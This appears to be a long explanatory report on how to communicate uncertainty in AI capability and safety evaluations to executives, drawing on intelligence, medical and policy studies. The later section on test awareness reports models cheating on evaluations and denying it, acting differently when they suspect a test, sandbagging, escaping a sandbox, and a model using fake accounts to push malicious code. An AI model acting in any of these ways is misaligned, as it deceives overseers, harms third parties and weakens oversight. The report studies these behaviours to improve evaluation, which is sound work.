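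### Who chooses the number

Someone has to estimate a number before it can go in a briefing, and Friedman and colleagues found a drawback at this step. They asked the 208 officials 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. A randomly chosen half answered with percentages, and the rest used seven standard terms, which the researchers later converted into numbers.

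The researchers scored each answer by squaring its distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. Giving a false statement a 70% chance scores 0.7², or 0.49, while giving it 90% scores 0.81, so overconfidence makes the score much worse. Officials who used percentages did 14% worse on average than those who used words. With other ways of converting the words into numbers, the gap was between 6% and 11%.

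The percentages did worse because they were too extreme. On average they were 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 for the words. Someone who feels nearly sure may write 95% without much thought, whereas the closest available term might be "very likely", which leaves more room for error. Among the more accurate half of the officials, the format made no significant difference. The researchers think training would help, and cite a forecasting project in which even an hour of training made people noticeably less overconfident.

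The people who give the numbers at AI companies therefore need practice. Testers know how to measure a model's score, but few of them have had their guesses about its real ability checked against what happened later. If a company suddenly asked them all for percentages, its briefings could become clearer even as the estimates in them got worse.

### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Testers may also leave out uncertainty because they expect it to make them look incompetent. The best-known test of this worry is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which covers five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others also saw a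 statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

People noticed the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust in the figures and their source only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. A range seems to show that somebody has worked out how wrong the figure could be, while a vague warning leaves readers to imagine the worst or ignore it.

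The slide about the 12 out of 40 has the more damaging kind of warning, "Elicitation may be incomplete", and omits the range of 18% to 45%, which would probably have reduced readers' trust only slightly. Newspaper readers are an imperfect comparison, because they have no money at stake in the unemployment rate, while an executive may be irritated by a range that could support either choice in a decision she has to make. The range also leaves out the testers' main doubt, which they can quantify only by making a judgement and labelling it as one.

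### The chance of harm or the chance of safety

A writer who uses a number must also choose whether to state the chance of harm or the chance of no harm. "A 10% chance of a serious incident" and "a 90% chance of no serious incident" are the same estimate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, advise people who brief AI executives to state the chance of harm, because the reassuring version may encourage risk-taking. They support this with a medical example, in which patients accept a drug more readily when told that 90% of people have no side effects.

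Older experiments partly support the advice. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors, patients and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave patients a better chance of living five years, but 10% died during the operation or soon afterwards. When participants read how many patients survived, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they read how many died. The wording swayed doctors about as much as patients.

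But describing outcomes as losses can also make people take more risks. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 of them for certain, 72% of participants preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it, and the rest chose the gamble.

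An executive judging a single proposal, such as whether to launch a model, faces a choice more like the surgery question. Hearing the chance of harm will probably make her more careful, as Barrett and colleagues expect. But if she reads that a delay will certainly lose the company a major customer, while a launch carries a 10% chance of a serious incident, she is choosing between a sure loss and a gamble. Describing both options by their harms could then make the launch more attractive. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction on AI executives.

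The advice also assumes that executives need to be more cautious. They may, but a tester who picks the wording for its effect has started to make the decision for them. It is more honest to report both numbers, and it takes little space, as in "The model completed 12 of the 40 dangerous tasks and failed 28." A slide that said only "The model failed 70% of the dangerous tasks" would be accurate but much too comforting.

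Companies do choose the more reassuring way to state a rate. Anthropic gave a success rate of more than 99% for its new Fable 5 filter. It could have said that fewer than 1 attempt in 100 gets through, which would have made it more natural for an official to ask how many attempts an attacker could make.

### "Very low", "low" and "somewhat likely"

When Anthropic raised its judgement of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in 2026, it did not say what range of probabilities each term covered. A reader could tell that the estimate had gone up, but not whether it had doubled or risen a hundredfold. For the same reason, nobody can tell how badly the incorrect summary in the Mythos 5 system card misled its readers.

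The company's August *Risk Report* uses words that appear on the intelligence scales. An American intelligence officer who read that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and applied her own scale, would take that as a 20% to 45% chance that they have them, and might be alarmed. Anthropic probably meant something much lower, but the report doesn't provide a scale. Saying that harm from an unnoticed fault is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated also sounds very different from saying there is a 40% chance that it would not be, though the two are equivalent if "somewhat likely" means 60%.

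Probabilities given in words are also hard to combine. If Anthropic's verdict depended on all eight of its supporting claims being true, and each had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all eight were true would be only 66% (0.95⁸). The claims may support one another, so the real figure could be higher, but readers can't do this calculation with "unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

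Sometimes a vague phrase is enough. "Could not rule out" fits a 2% chance as well as a 60% chance, but the companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they "could not rule out" a biological danger had decided to act in either case. Kent recommended the word "possible" for important dangers whose odds nobody can estimate, so that leaders would know to plan for them. An executive deciding how much money or time to spend on a danger needs a more precise estimate.

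A verbal scale borrowed from intelligence agencies would be too coarse for catastrophic risks. The lowest term on the British scale, "remote chance", covers everything up to about 5%. A 1-in-20 chance of a catastrophe would get the same label as a 1-in-10,000 chance, although few people would treat them alike. Evaluators need numbers to distinguish them, but they have very little experience from which to estimate probabilities that small.

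They are better placed to estimate whether a model will do well on a repeat of the test. For the model that completed 12 of 40 tasks, a briefing could say:

> The model completed 12 of 40 tasks, below our threshold of 20. The testers think it could do more with better tools, and they put its chance of reaching 20 at about one in three. This figure is based on their judgement, and their individual estimates ranged from 15% to 60%.

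Writing "one in three" avoids a second "30%" that a hurried reader could confuse with the score. It is also clearer than "unlikely", the word that both intelligence scales would allow. Kent warned that calling a 30% chance "improbable" gives too negative an impression when the subject is important. The testers can then run the better test and compare the result with their estimate. After a few dozen models, the company would know whether events that its testers give a one-in-three chance happen about a third of the time.

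## How can a briefing show how strong the evidence behind a result is?

When testers estimate that a model has a one in three chance of reaching a danger threshold, the figure doesn't show whether they studied the model for months or guessed. Intelligence analysts therefore distinguish probability, the estimated chance that a statement is true, from confidence, the strength of the basis for that estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, give the example of an analyst who says a candidate has a 50% chance of winning an election. She may have a rigorous study showing that the race is even, or she may know nothing about it.

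Official reports can blur the difference between how likely a claim is and how confident analysts are in that estimate. A 2002 US intelligence estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the analysts could have meant they were 90% sure, or only 60% sure but mostly in agreement with one another. The agencies' own definitions of confidence don't help much, because they combine source quality, gaps in knowledge, strength of reasoning and the chance of deception in a single scale.

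### Three parts of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts, which a briefing can report separately:

| Part of confidence | What the reader needs to know | For the model that completed 12 of 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the evidence | How much the estimate rests on facts about this case rather than on earlier assumptions | One test, which the testers distrust |
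| Range of reasonable opinion | How far apart informed people's estimates are | From 15% to 60% |
| Responsiveness to new information | How much the estimate could change with the time and money available | Probably a lot, if the testers can repeat the test with better tools |

Agreement among analysts is not a reliable sign of how strong their evidence is. Climate scientists base their forecasts on detailed simulations, yet teams that use different models or data often reach different answers. Analysts who share an assumption, meanwhile, may all be sure of something that none of them has checked.

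Responsiveness depends partly on how much more study the reader is willing to fund or wait for. For example, any estimate of the chance that the United States and China will go to war by 2030 is largely speculation, and experts can reasonably disagree. But another month of study would probably change few of their estimates, so a leader would gain little by waiting.

For an executive about to launch a model, responsiveness may matter most, because the best decision can depend on how much another test could reveal, even when the probability of a problem is the same. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a one-in-three chance that the model is above the threshold. If it is, launching without extra safeguards will cost the company $30 million, so the expected cost of launching without them is $10 million. The safeguards cost $6 million, and delaying the launch for a repeat test costs $2 million.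 If the repeat test would settle the question, running it first is the cheapest option, with an expected cost of $4 million ($2 million for the delay plus a one-in-three chance of paying $6 million for safeguards). If the repeat test would have the same flaws as the original, the company would still need the safeguards afterwards and would spend $8 million in total, so it is better to add them straight away for $6 million.

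By the same arithmetic, a one-in-three chance counts the same whether it comes from a careful study or a hunch. The reliability of the evidence still matters when a decision harms somebody and the decision-maker has to justify it. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare this with a criminal trial, in which jurors need concrete evidence as well as a strong belief that the defendant is guilty.

### A reactor in Syria and a compound in Pakistan

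In 2007, Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush about a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. By Hayden's account, he said the reactor was certainly part of a weapons programme, but he couldn't find the rest of the programme, such as a plant for reprocessing the fuel or any sign of work on a bomb, so he could offer the conclusion only "with low confidence". Bush replied that his policy of striking first required an imminent threat, which low confidence made very difficult to show, and he decided not to attack. Israel bombed the site later that year.

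The phrase "low confidence" left out much of what Hayden's analysts thought. They were nearly certain and agreed with one another. Friedman and Zeckhauser write that the analysts had no reliable evidence that the site was military, but later write that their evidence was more reliable than the evidence about Osama bin Laden's hiding place. Both descriptions may be fair if the analysts knew a lot about the building and little about what Syria would do with it. A briefer who reports low confidence should therefore say which claim it applies to.

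Bush also had little reason to hurry. The analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and they had good ways to keep learning about it.

President Obama was in a different position in spring 2011, when he had to decide whether to raid bin Laden's suspected compound in Pakistan. The previous autumn he had asked for other ways to find out who was inside. By spring the CIA had run out of ideas, and each week of waiting added to the risk that the people in the compound would notice the surveillance. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that this was the only major part of the uncertainty that had changed since the autumn, and that it was decisive.

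Obama asked why the CIA estimates of 95% and 60% differed. Michael Morell, the deputy director who had given the lower one, explained that the agency's counterterrorism officials trusted their methods because of recent successes. His own experience with the intelligence on Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. The gap therefore came at least partly from their experience with earlier cases, and more facts about the compound might not have closed it.

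Obama ordered the bin Laden raid on much weaker odds than Bush had about the Syrian reactor, so probability alone didn't determine either decision. But the comparison can't show how much confidence mattered, because attacking another country's reactor is very different from raiding a terrorist's house, and the accounts come from the memoirs of Hayden and Morell.

### What officials did with each part

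In August 2016, Friedman and Zeckhauser ran an experiment on 223 national security officials at the National War College in Washington. Most were American military officers, and about a third were civilians. Each official read three imaginary proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and restrictions on air travel after a reported terrorist plot.

The researchers randomly varied four facts in each scenario. In the hostage rescue scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at either 60% or 75%. The other three facts were whether the analysts had little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether they disagreed minimally or significantly, and whether they expected more investigation to change their estimate substantially. Officials then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with four statements, including that leaders should approve the proposal and that leaders should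 gather more information first.

Each of the three parts of confidence significantly changed the answers to at least two of the four questions. Officials were more willing to act when the analysts agreed and when the estimate was unlikely to change. Reliable evidence also seemed to increase support for action, but this effect narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). The reliability of the evidence had its largest effect on whether officials thought the decision would be hard to defend in public.

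Disagreement and responsiveness interacted when officials considered whether to wait. Their average support for gathering more information was:

| | The estimate could change | The estimate is unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree minimally | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When more investigation could change the estimate, officials wanted to wait whether or not the analysts disagreed. When it couldn't, they were still 0.70 points keener to wait if the analysts disagreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but that is debatable, because rebels might move the hostages during the delay and the officials had just read that the analysts did not expect to learn much. An AI executive who hears that her testers disagree may similarly postpone a launch when no better test is available, though she would do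 better to spend the time on safeguards.

The officials were given each part in a plain sentence, so the experiment shows that they could use the information but not that they would have asked for it. The researchers acknowledge that it also doesn't show how large the effects would be in a real decision.

Testers would be able to supply the three parts without much training. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online each made ten political forecasts and rated their confidence in all three ways on five-point scales. They gave the same rating to all three parts only 17% of the time, and the differences followed a consistent pattern from question to question. For the 12 out of 40, a briefing that already gives the testers' odds and their range would need only two more sentences:

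> The estimate rests on one test and on the testers' experience with earlier models. Two more weeks of testing with better tools would probably change it substantially.

### How far a result should move an estimate

A reader who knows how strong the evidence is still has to decide how much to change her mind. Suppose an official believes that a model can complete about 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so she thinks there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true figure is between 10% and 30%. A new test then gives a score of 50%. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, use a standard rule for how far she should move:

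*k* = prior variance / (prior variance + result variance)

The variance is the standard deviation squared, and the prior is what she believed before the test. *k* is how far she should move from her old estimate toward the new result, as a share of the distance between them. Laboratory studies use the same measure for the weight that volunteers give to advice.

| Standard deviation of the result | *k* | New estimate |
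|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5 | 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 35% |
| 30 points | 100 / (100 + 900) = 0.1 | 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 23% |

A reader who neglects variance pays too little attention to how precise the 50% is. If she treats every result as though its standard deviation were 20 points, *k* is 0.2 and she moves to 26% both times. That is a shift of 6 points, when she should move 15 after the precise test and 3 after the imprecise one.

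The number of tasks gives a rough idea of how precise a score is. From chance alone, a score of 50% has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points with 25 tasks and 25 percentage points with 4 tasks.

### Good news and wide margins

Vivalt and Coville compared real readers with this rule. They recruited about 400 people, including government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment before and after reading the results of imaginary studies. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the participant had expected, and how wide the confidence intervals were.

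People gave more weight to good news. The difference in *k* was 0.17 when the researchers kept values between −0.5 and 1.5, but it fell to 0.08, which could be chance, when they kept only values from 0 to 1. The choice of range matters because the answers were very noisy. Only 55% of the values fell between 0 and 1, so nearly half the answers either moved away from the evidence or overshot it.

The evidence that readers underused the intervals is mixed. The difference between wide and narrow intervals was statistically significant in only one of the three main analyses. A separate calculation suggested that the typical participant treated results as more precise than they were. After reading six studies, this participant would give a 95% range about 2.2 percentage points wide when it should be 3.2.

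Participants did respond to precision when they had money to allocate. In another part of the study, 308 of them divided a small fund between cash payments to families, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Wide intervals in the results for cash payments reduced the share of the fund given to those payments by 8.4 percentage points, from an average of about 36%, and increased the share for research by 5.7 points. People who update their beliefs badly may still recognise an imprecise result and prefer to fund more research.

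The government officials also started out more certain than the researchers, despite being less familiar with the programmes. Under the rule, the more certain people are at the start, the less new evidence should change their estimate. If the official in the example had started with a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 10, even the precise test should have moved her estimate only from 20% to 26%.

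An executive who wants to launch a model might give more weight to a low score on a test of dangerous abilities than to a high one, because the low score is good news for her. The workshop experiments can't show that she would, because they involved school programmes.

Vivalt and Coville tested ways to show precision in a follow-up with 877 online workers, who bid tokens for study results that could help them win a bonus. Showing the equivalent sample size instead of a confidence interval brought bids slightly closer to those of a perfectly rational bidder. For the most precise result, the rational bid was about 40 tokens, and the workers offered 26 when they saw the sample size and 22 when they saw the interval. For the least precise result, the rational bid was 5 tokens, and they offered 15 with the sample size and 17 with the interval. The workers also offered more for a 99% interval than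 for a 95% interval that conveyed the same information, so many of them probably did not understand what the intervals meant. Officials may understand intervals better than online workers, 90% of whom failed the researchers' screening questions in this round.

This gives AI evaluators some reason to write "12 of 40 tasks" instead of "30%". The range of 18% to 45% is still worth including, but the number of tasks is harder to misunderstand.

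### Errors that more tasks won't fix

The updating rule assumes that a test is as likely to score a model too high as too low. Under-elicitation breaks this assumption by making scores too low. Adding more tasks of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this bias.

A reader can allow for this if the testers estimate the size of the error. Suppose an executive expected the model that completed 12 of 40 tasks to succeed on 40% of them, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Chance alone gives the 30% score a standard deviation of about 7 points. If she took the score at face value, she would lower her estimate to about 33%. Now suppose the testers think the score is about 15 points too low, and that this correction has a standard deviation of 15 points. The corrected result is 45%, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. Her estimate should then rise to 41%,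 which should make her slightly more worried about the model than she was before the test.

In May 2026, UK AISI estimated how quickly models were improving at hacking. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), which made the models easier to compare but understated what they could do. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute had used up to 100 million tokens in other experiments, and that recent models benefited most from larger budgets. The limit therefore probably understated new models' abilities more than old ones'. A briefing could report scores at several token budgets and state whether the score was still rising at the largest.

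Scores can also be too high. UK AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or interfering with the test software. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that when testers asked the models about this, they admitted it and called it wrong less than half the time. A model might score 30% because the testers failed to bring out its full ability, because it found some answers online, or both. Testers who warn that a score may be off should say whether it may be too high or too low.

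### When a model suspects a test

UK AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering this doesn't necessarily change how the model behaves. Anthropic's figure for how often suspicion affected a real choice was 43%, up from 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema.

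A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so a low overall rate of bad behaviour in testing could hide a much higher rate when it doesn't suspect one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test scenarios, and only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects a test in half the scenarios, it misbehaves in 6% of the others, and if it suspects a test in 90% of them, it misbehaves in 30% of the others.

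OpenAI researchers found the opposite in a November 2026 study. They compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings. They succeeded only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The study covered one kind of behaviour, and its test cases only roughly matched the real ones, but it shows that a briefer can't assume test awareness makes a model look safer than it is.

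People can also reasonably disagree about what a result means when a model may know it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AISI hacking exercise in July 2026. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being watched. An official who hears only that newer models behaved better would not know about this disagreement, and so could not judge how reassuring the result is.

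Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence even if the model says it thought the situation was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Such a result shows that the model can behave this way but, as the OpenAI study suggests, may not show how often it would do so in ordinary use.

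A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic warned in August that a model could do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Better prompts and software tools would not necessarily correct the score.

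A briefing should report how often the model identified a scenario as a possible test and how its behaviour differed in those cases. If the testers don't know how its behaviour differed, a range based only on the number of scenarios will look more precise than it is.

### "Cannot be ruled out"

When testers report that a danger "cannot be ruled out", they are describing the evidence more than the danger. One company might use the phrase because it has run no suitable test and needs one. Another might use it because it has run six tests with conflicting results, and it may need a better way to interpret them. A briefing should explain what evidence would have ruled the danger out and how long it would take to get.

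Anthropic acted on this kind of uncertainty in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that the company could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic added filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and used more than 100 security controls to keep thieves from copying the model.

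Bush and Anthropic's leaders both lacked firm evidence of a threat, but they applied opposite burdens of proof. Bush wanted good evidence before he would act, while Anthropic's policy at the time required the protections unless the company had shown that a model was far enough below a capability threshold. Anthropic described its decision as erring on the side of caution, but on a plain reading of that policy it may have had little choice.

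The consequences of being wrong also differed. Nobody can undo an air strike, whereas Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The filters used some computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions. Anthropic also had a reason to add the protections even if Opus 4 turned out to be safe, because it wanted to practise using them before a later model clearly needed them.

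Weak evidence can therefore support either action or delay. A burden of proof like Anthropic's makes sense when precautions have few downsides and can be reversed. It would be harder to defend for something like permanently withdrawing a useful model, because testers can almost never rule out every danger.

### Safety cases

Companies can bring their evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett and colleagues examine one that begins with the claim that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". That claim rests on two narrower ones, that the system would not make conventional cyberattacks significantly easier and that it could not produce new kinds of attack. These rest on further claims, which are supported by test results and other evidence.

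Reviewers look for doubts that would defeat a claim if they turned out to be right, such as the testers' suspicion about the 12 out of 40. Under Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues use, the claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability would count as unsupported until someone had investigated that suspicion. A summary therefore could not report "below threshold" and mention the suspicion only in a footnote.

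Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves, meaning the probability that its argument adequately supports its main claim. Even a small section with seven components needed 99.3% confidence in each one to reach 95% overall, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubt that anyone can be that confident in judgments about how attackers will use a new technology.

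Calculating confidence in a claim can show which doubts to investigate first. In a worked example with made-up figures, confidence in one claim was 17%. Ruling out the worry that a new kind of attack might go unnoticed for weeks would raise it to 25%. Ruling out the worry that staff under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 20%, and would take more work. An executive with money for one investigation would learn more from this comparison than from the 17%, which depends on figures that nobody can measure well. The developers of Assurance 2.0 also recommend using the numbers mainly for comparisons.

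Multiplying the probabilities is right only when every part of the argument has to hold. When several lines of evidence support the same claim, they can be stronger together than any one of them alone. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive fault nobody has noticed. The four supporting claims are each weaker, at "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and draw on past models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training process and tests of behaviour.

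Combining lines of evidence works only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose the chance of a hidden fault starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and each independent line of evidence cuts the odds to a quarter. One line reduces the chance to about 6%, and two reduce it to about 1.5%. But if both rely on tests that the model recognised, the second may add almost nothing, leaving the chance near 6%. A safety case should therefore identify which of its claims would fail together if the model had behaved differently because it suspected a test.

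For executives, Barrett and colleagues recommend a one-page chart that rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of scientific agreement, alongside a figure for overall confidence. The chart doesn't show how much an executive could learn by waiting. A signed statement, which they suggest an evaluator could add, comes closer. It gives a verdict, explains why the evidence is or isn't sufficient, and identifies what evidence could prove the verdict wrong. If the evaluator also estimated how long it would take to get that evidence, an executive could weigh the drawbacks of a delay against what she might learn from it.

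Barrett and colleagues recommend that people who didn't design such charts run randomised trials to check that decision-makers understand them. The team has not yet tested its own charts.

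## How do a reader's knowledge, beliefs and interests change what a result means to them?

Two executives can read the same briefing about an AI model and disagree about the danger. One may not understand the statistics, while the other may understand them but already feel sure that the model is safe, or have a lot of money at stake in the launch. These causes need different remedies, because a statistics course will do little to help someone who misreads a table because she dislikes what it shows. Almost all the evidence about these causes comes from outside AI.

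### Ministers and graphs

*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, found that ministers and non-expert civil servants often struggled to understand scientific advice or question it. In May 2020, after a meeting about schools, Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his private notes that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, was "clearly bamboozled". That summer he wrote that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand" and couldn't grasp doubling times. Vallance told the inquiry he thought Johnson had given up science at 15, according to City AM's *Boris Johnson was 'bamboozled' by Covid-19 data, Vallance tells inquiry*.

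The notes record only Vallance's impressions at the end of stressful days, and he said that Johnson's difficulty was not unique. Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, said many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material. The notes don't show that Johnson would have made different decisions if he had understood the graphs.

People who read AI evaluations need to understand relative risk and doubling times. A model that doubles a novice's chance of making a weapon might raise it from 5% to 10%, or from one in a million to two in a million. UK AISI's estimate of how fast models are improving at hacking went from a doubling every 8 months to one every 4.7 months. That means almost sixfold growth in a year instead of less than threefold, but an official who can't work with doubling times might take the change for a technical revision.

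Ministers also mistook scenarios, which estimate what would happen under stated conditions, for forecasts of what will happen. In autumn 2020, scientists drafted scenarios of the worst that could realistically happen if the government took no countermeasures. The government used them to help justify a second lockdown. Newspapers and politicians then attacked the scientists when events didn't match the scenarios, even though the scenarios had assumed there would be no lockdown.

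Readers can easily mistake an AI evaluation result for a forecast of ordinary use. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of Anthropic's scenarios. A minister who made this mistake would expect about 3 escapes in every 100 ordinary uses.

The scientists tried hard to prevent these misunderstandings by writing explanatory documents, briefing journalists, answering officials' questions and lending two of their members to the government's Covid-19 team. Hallett found that the misunderstandings persisted. She recommends preparing a training module on the main concepts for decision-makers to take at the start of an emergency. But they have the least time to learn then, and Vallance noted that Johnson remembered the types of Covid test for one session and then forgot them. An AI company could instead train its board between launches.

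### Teaching officials to weigh evidence

Longer training can change what officials do with evidence. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on about 200 people entering Pakistan's public service. The researchers call them deputy ministers, but they were civil servants at a training academy (World Bank, *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*).

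Participants were assigned by lottery to receive either a textbook on how researchers tell causes from coincidences or a self-help book. Everyone wrote two essays about their book. Some months later, they watched a lecture by its author and discussed it.

About six months after the lottery, the officials chose between computer labs and deworming treatment for schools in a small city. The researchers recommended the computer labs, so that anyone who wanted to please them would choose those. The officials then read about a randomised trial in which deworming had raised people's hourly earnings by 13% some 20 years later, and chose again. Among those who had studied the textbook, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. Those who had read the self-help book were generally unmoved, and some shifted their beliefs against the evidence.

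Only trained officials who had expected a smaller benefit changed their choice, which suggests that they were responding to the result itself. The training also worked about equally well for people with high and low scores on the mathematics entrance exam, which is encouraging for officials with little technical background.

Mehmood and colleagues taught Pakistani officials to value randomised trials and then showed them one. The experiment doesn't show whether the officials would have spotted a badly run trial. A comparable experiment for AI would teach executives about under-elicitation, then test whether they responded differently to results from a strong test and a weak one. The officials also had to do the work because it counted towards their graduation and could affect their careers, and few chief executives would accept those terms.

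### Knowing what a number is worth

A reader may understand every number in a briefing and still not know how much those numbers should matter. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) studied this problem with US federal employees. The sample was 192 employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. Each employee read descriptions of six imaginary programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would fund each one. The descriptions varied in how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it affected the outcomes that ultimately mattered.

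The employees' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33 with respect to impact, so they were willing to pay only about 26% more for a programme that did twice as much good (2^0.33 ≈ 1.26). Showing two similar programmes side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, which made twice the impact worth about 50% more to them. A calculator that converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person raised the elasticity by 0.20.

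An official may have good reasons, such as a tight budget, not to pay twice as much for twice the impact, but those reasons would apply however the programmes were displayed. The calculator added no new facts, so at least part of the problem was that officials found the numbers hard to use.

The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that the aids also made people more certain of their answers, and that people who said they had experience with evaluation were no more sensitive to impact than the rest. A company therefore can't assume that a director who has read many evaluations will know how to interpret the next one.

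An AI evaluator could easily copy the side-by-side display by putting a new model's score next to an older model's score and the capability threshold. Toma and Bell's calculator would be harder to copy because it only had to divide known figures, whereas one that turned test scores into expected harm would depend on guesses about who would misuse the model. Such a calculator might make executives more certain without giving them better grounds.

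Officials may also notice the size of a result much more than the quality of the study behind it. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, asked 1,713 US local government employees to compare imaginary programmes. The researchers randomly varied up to 15 facts about each one and measured how each fact affected the chance that people would recommend it:

| Change in the evidence | Effect on the chance of a recommendation |
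|---|---|
| A large effect instead of none | +28 percentage points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
| A randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 points, which could be chance |

A large effect even made an otherwise identical study seem more trustworthy. People were also over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they read the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. An AI score that rises from 10% to 15% has gone up by 5 percentage points, or by 50%, and the 50% figure will probably sound more important.

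Only 0.7% of the people Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and few of those who did were senior. They had 15 facts to compare, so they could also easily overlook the number of participants. In Vivalt and Coville's study, people had less to read and were allocating real money, and they did give less to a programme with imprecise results.

Still, a briefer shouldn't rely on readers to work out what a flaw in a test means. If the testers think a score of 30% should be nearer 45%, they should report both figures together.

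### How far people move towards advice

A reader who understands a result still compares it with what she already believes. Suppose an executive thinks the model that completed 12 of 40 tasks has an 8% chance of reaching the threshold in a better test. The testers put the chance at 33%, and she revises her estimate to 18%. She has moved 10 of the 25 points between her first estimate and theirs, so her weight on the advice, as laboratory studies measure it, is 10/25 = 0.4.

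In 2022, Phoebe Bailey and colleagues combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found that people gave another person's estimate an average weight of about 0.39, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. When two people are equally well informed, each should usually give the other's estimate a weight of about 0.5, because averaging cancels out some of their errors. An executive who hasn't worked with a model should normally give more weight than that to the estimates of testers who have spent weeks with it.

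Ordinary discounting of this kind can change a decision. In the earlier example, launching a model above the threshold without safeguards costs $30 million, so the $6 million safeguards are worth buying if the chance that the model is above the threshold is over 20%. The testers' estimate of 33% would justify buying them, but the executive won't because her own estimate is 18%.

Power seems to make people discount advice more. Kelly See and colleagues reported four studies of this in 2011. In one, professionals who said they had more power got lower ratings from coworkers for willingness to take advice. In two others, the researchers made randomly chosen participants feel more powerful, and those participants gave advice less weight. They were also more confident, which seemed to explain much of the effect.

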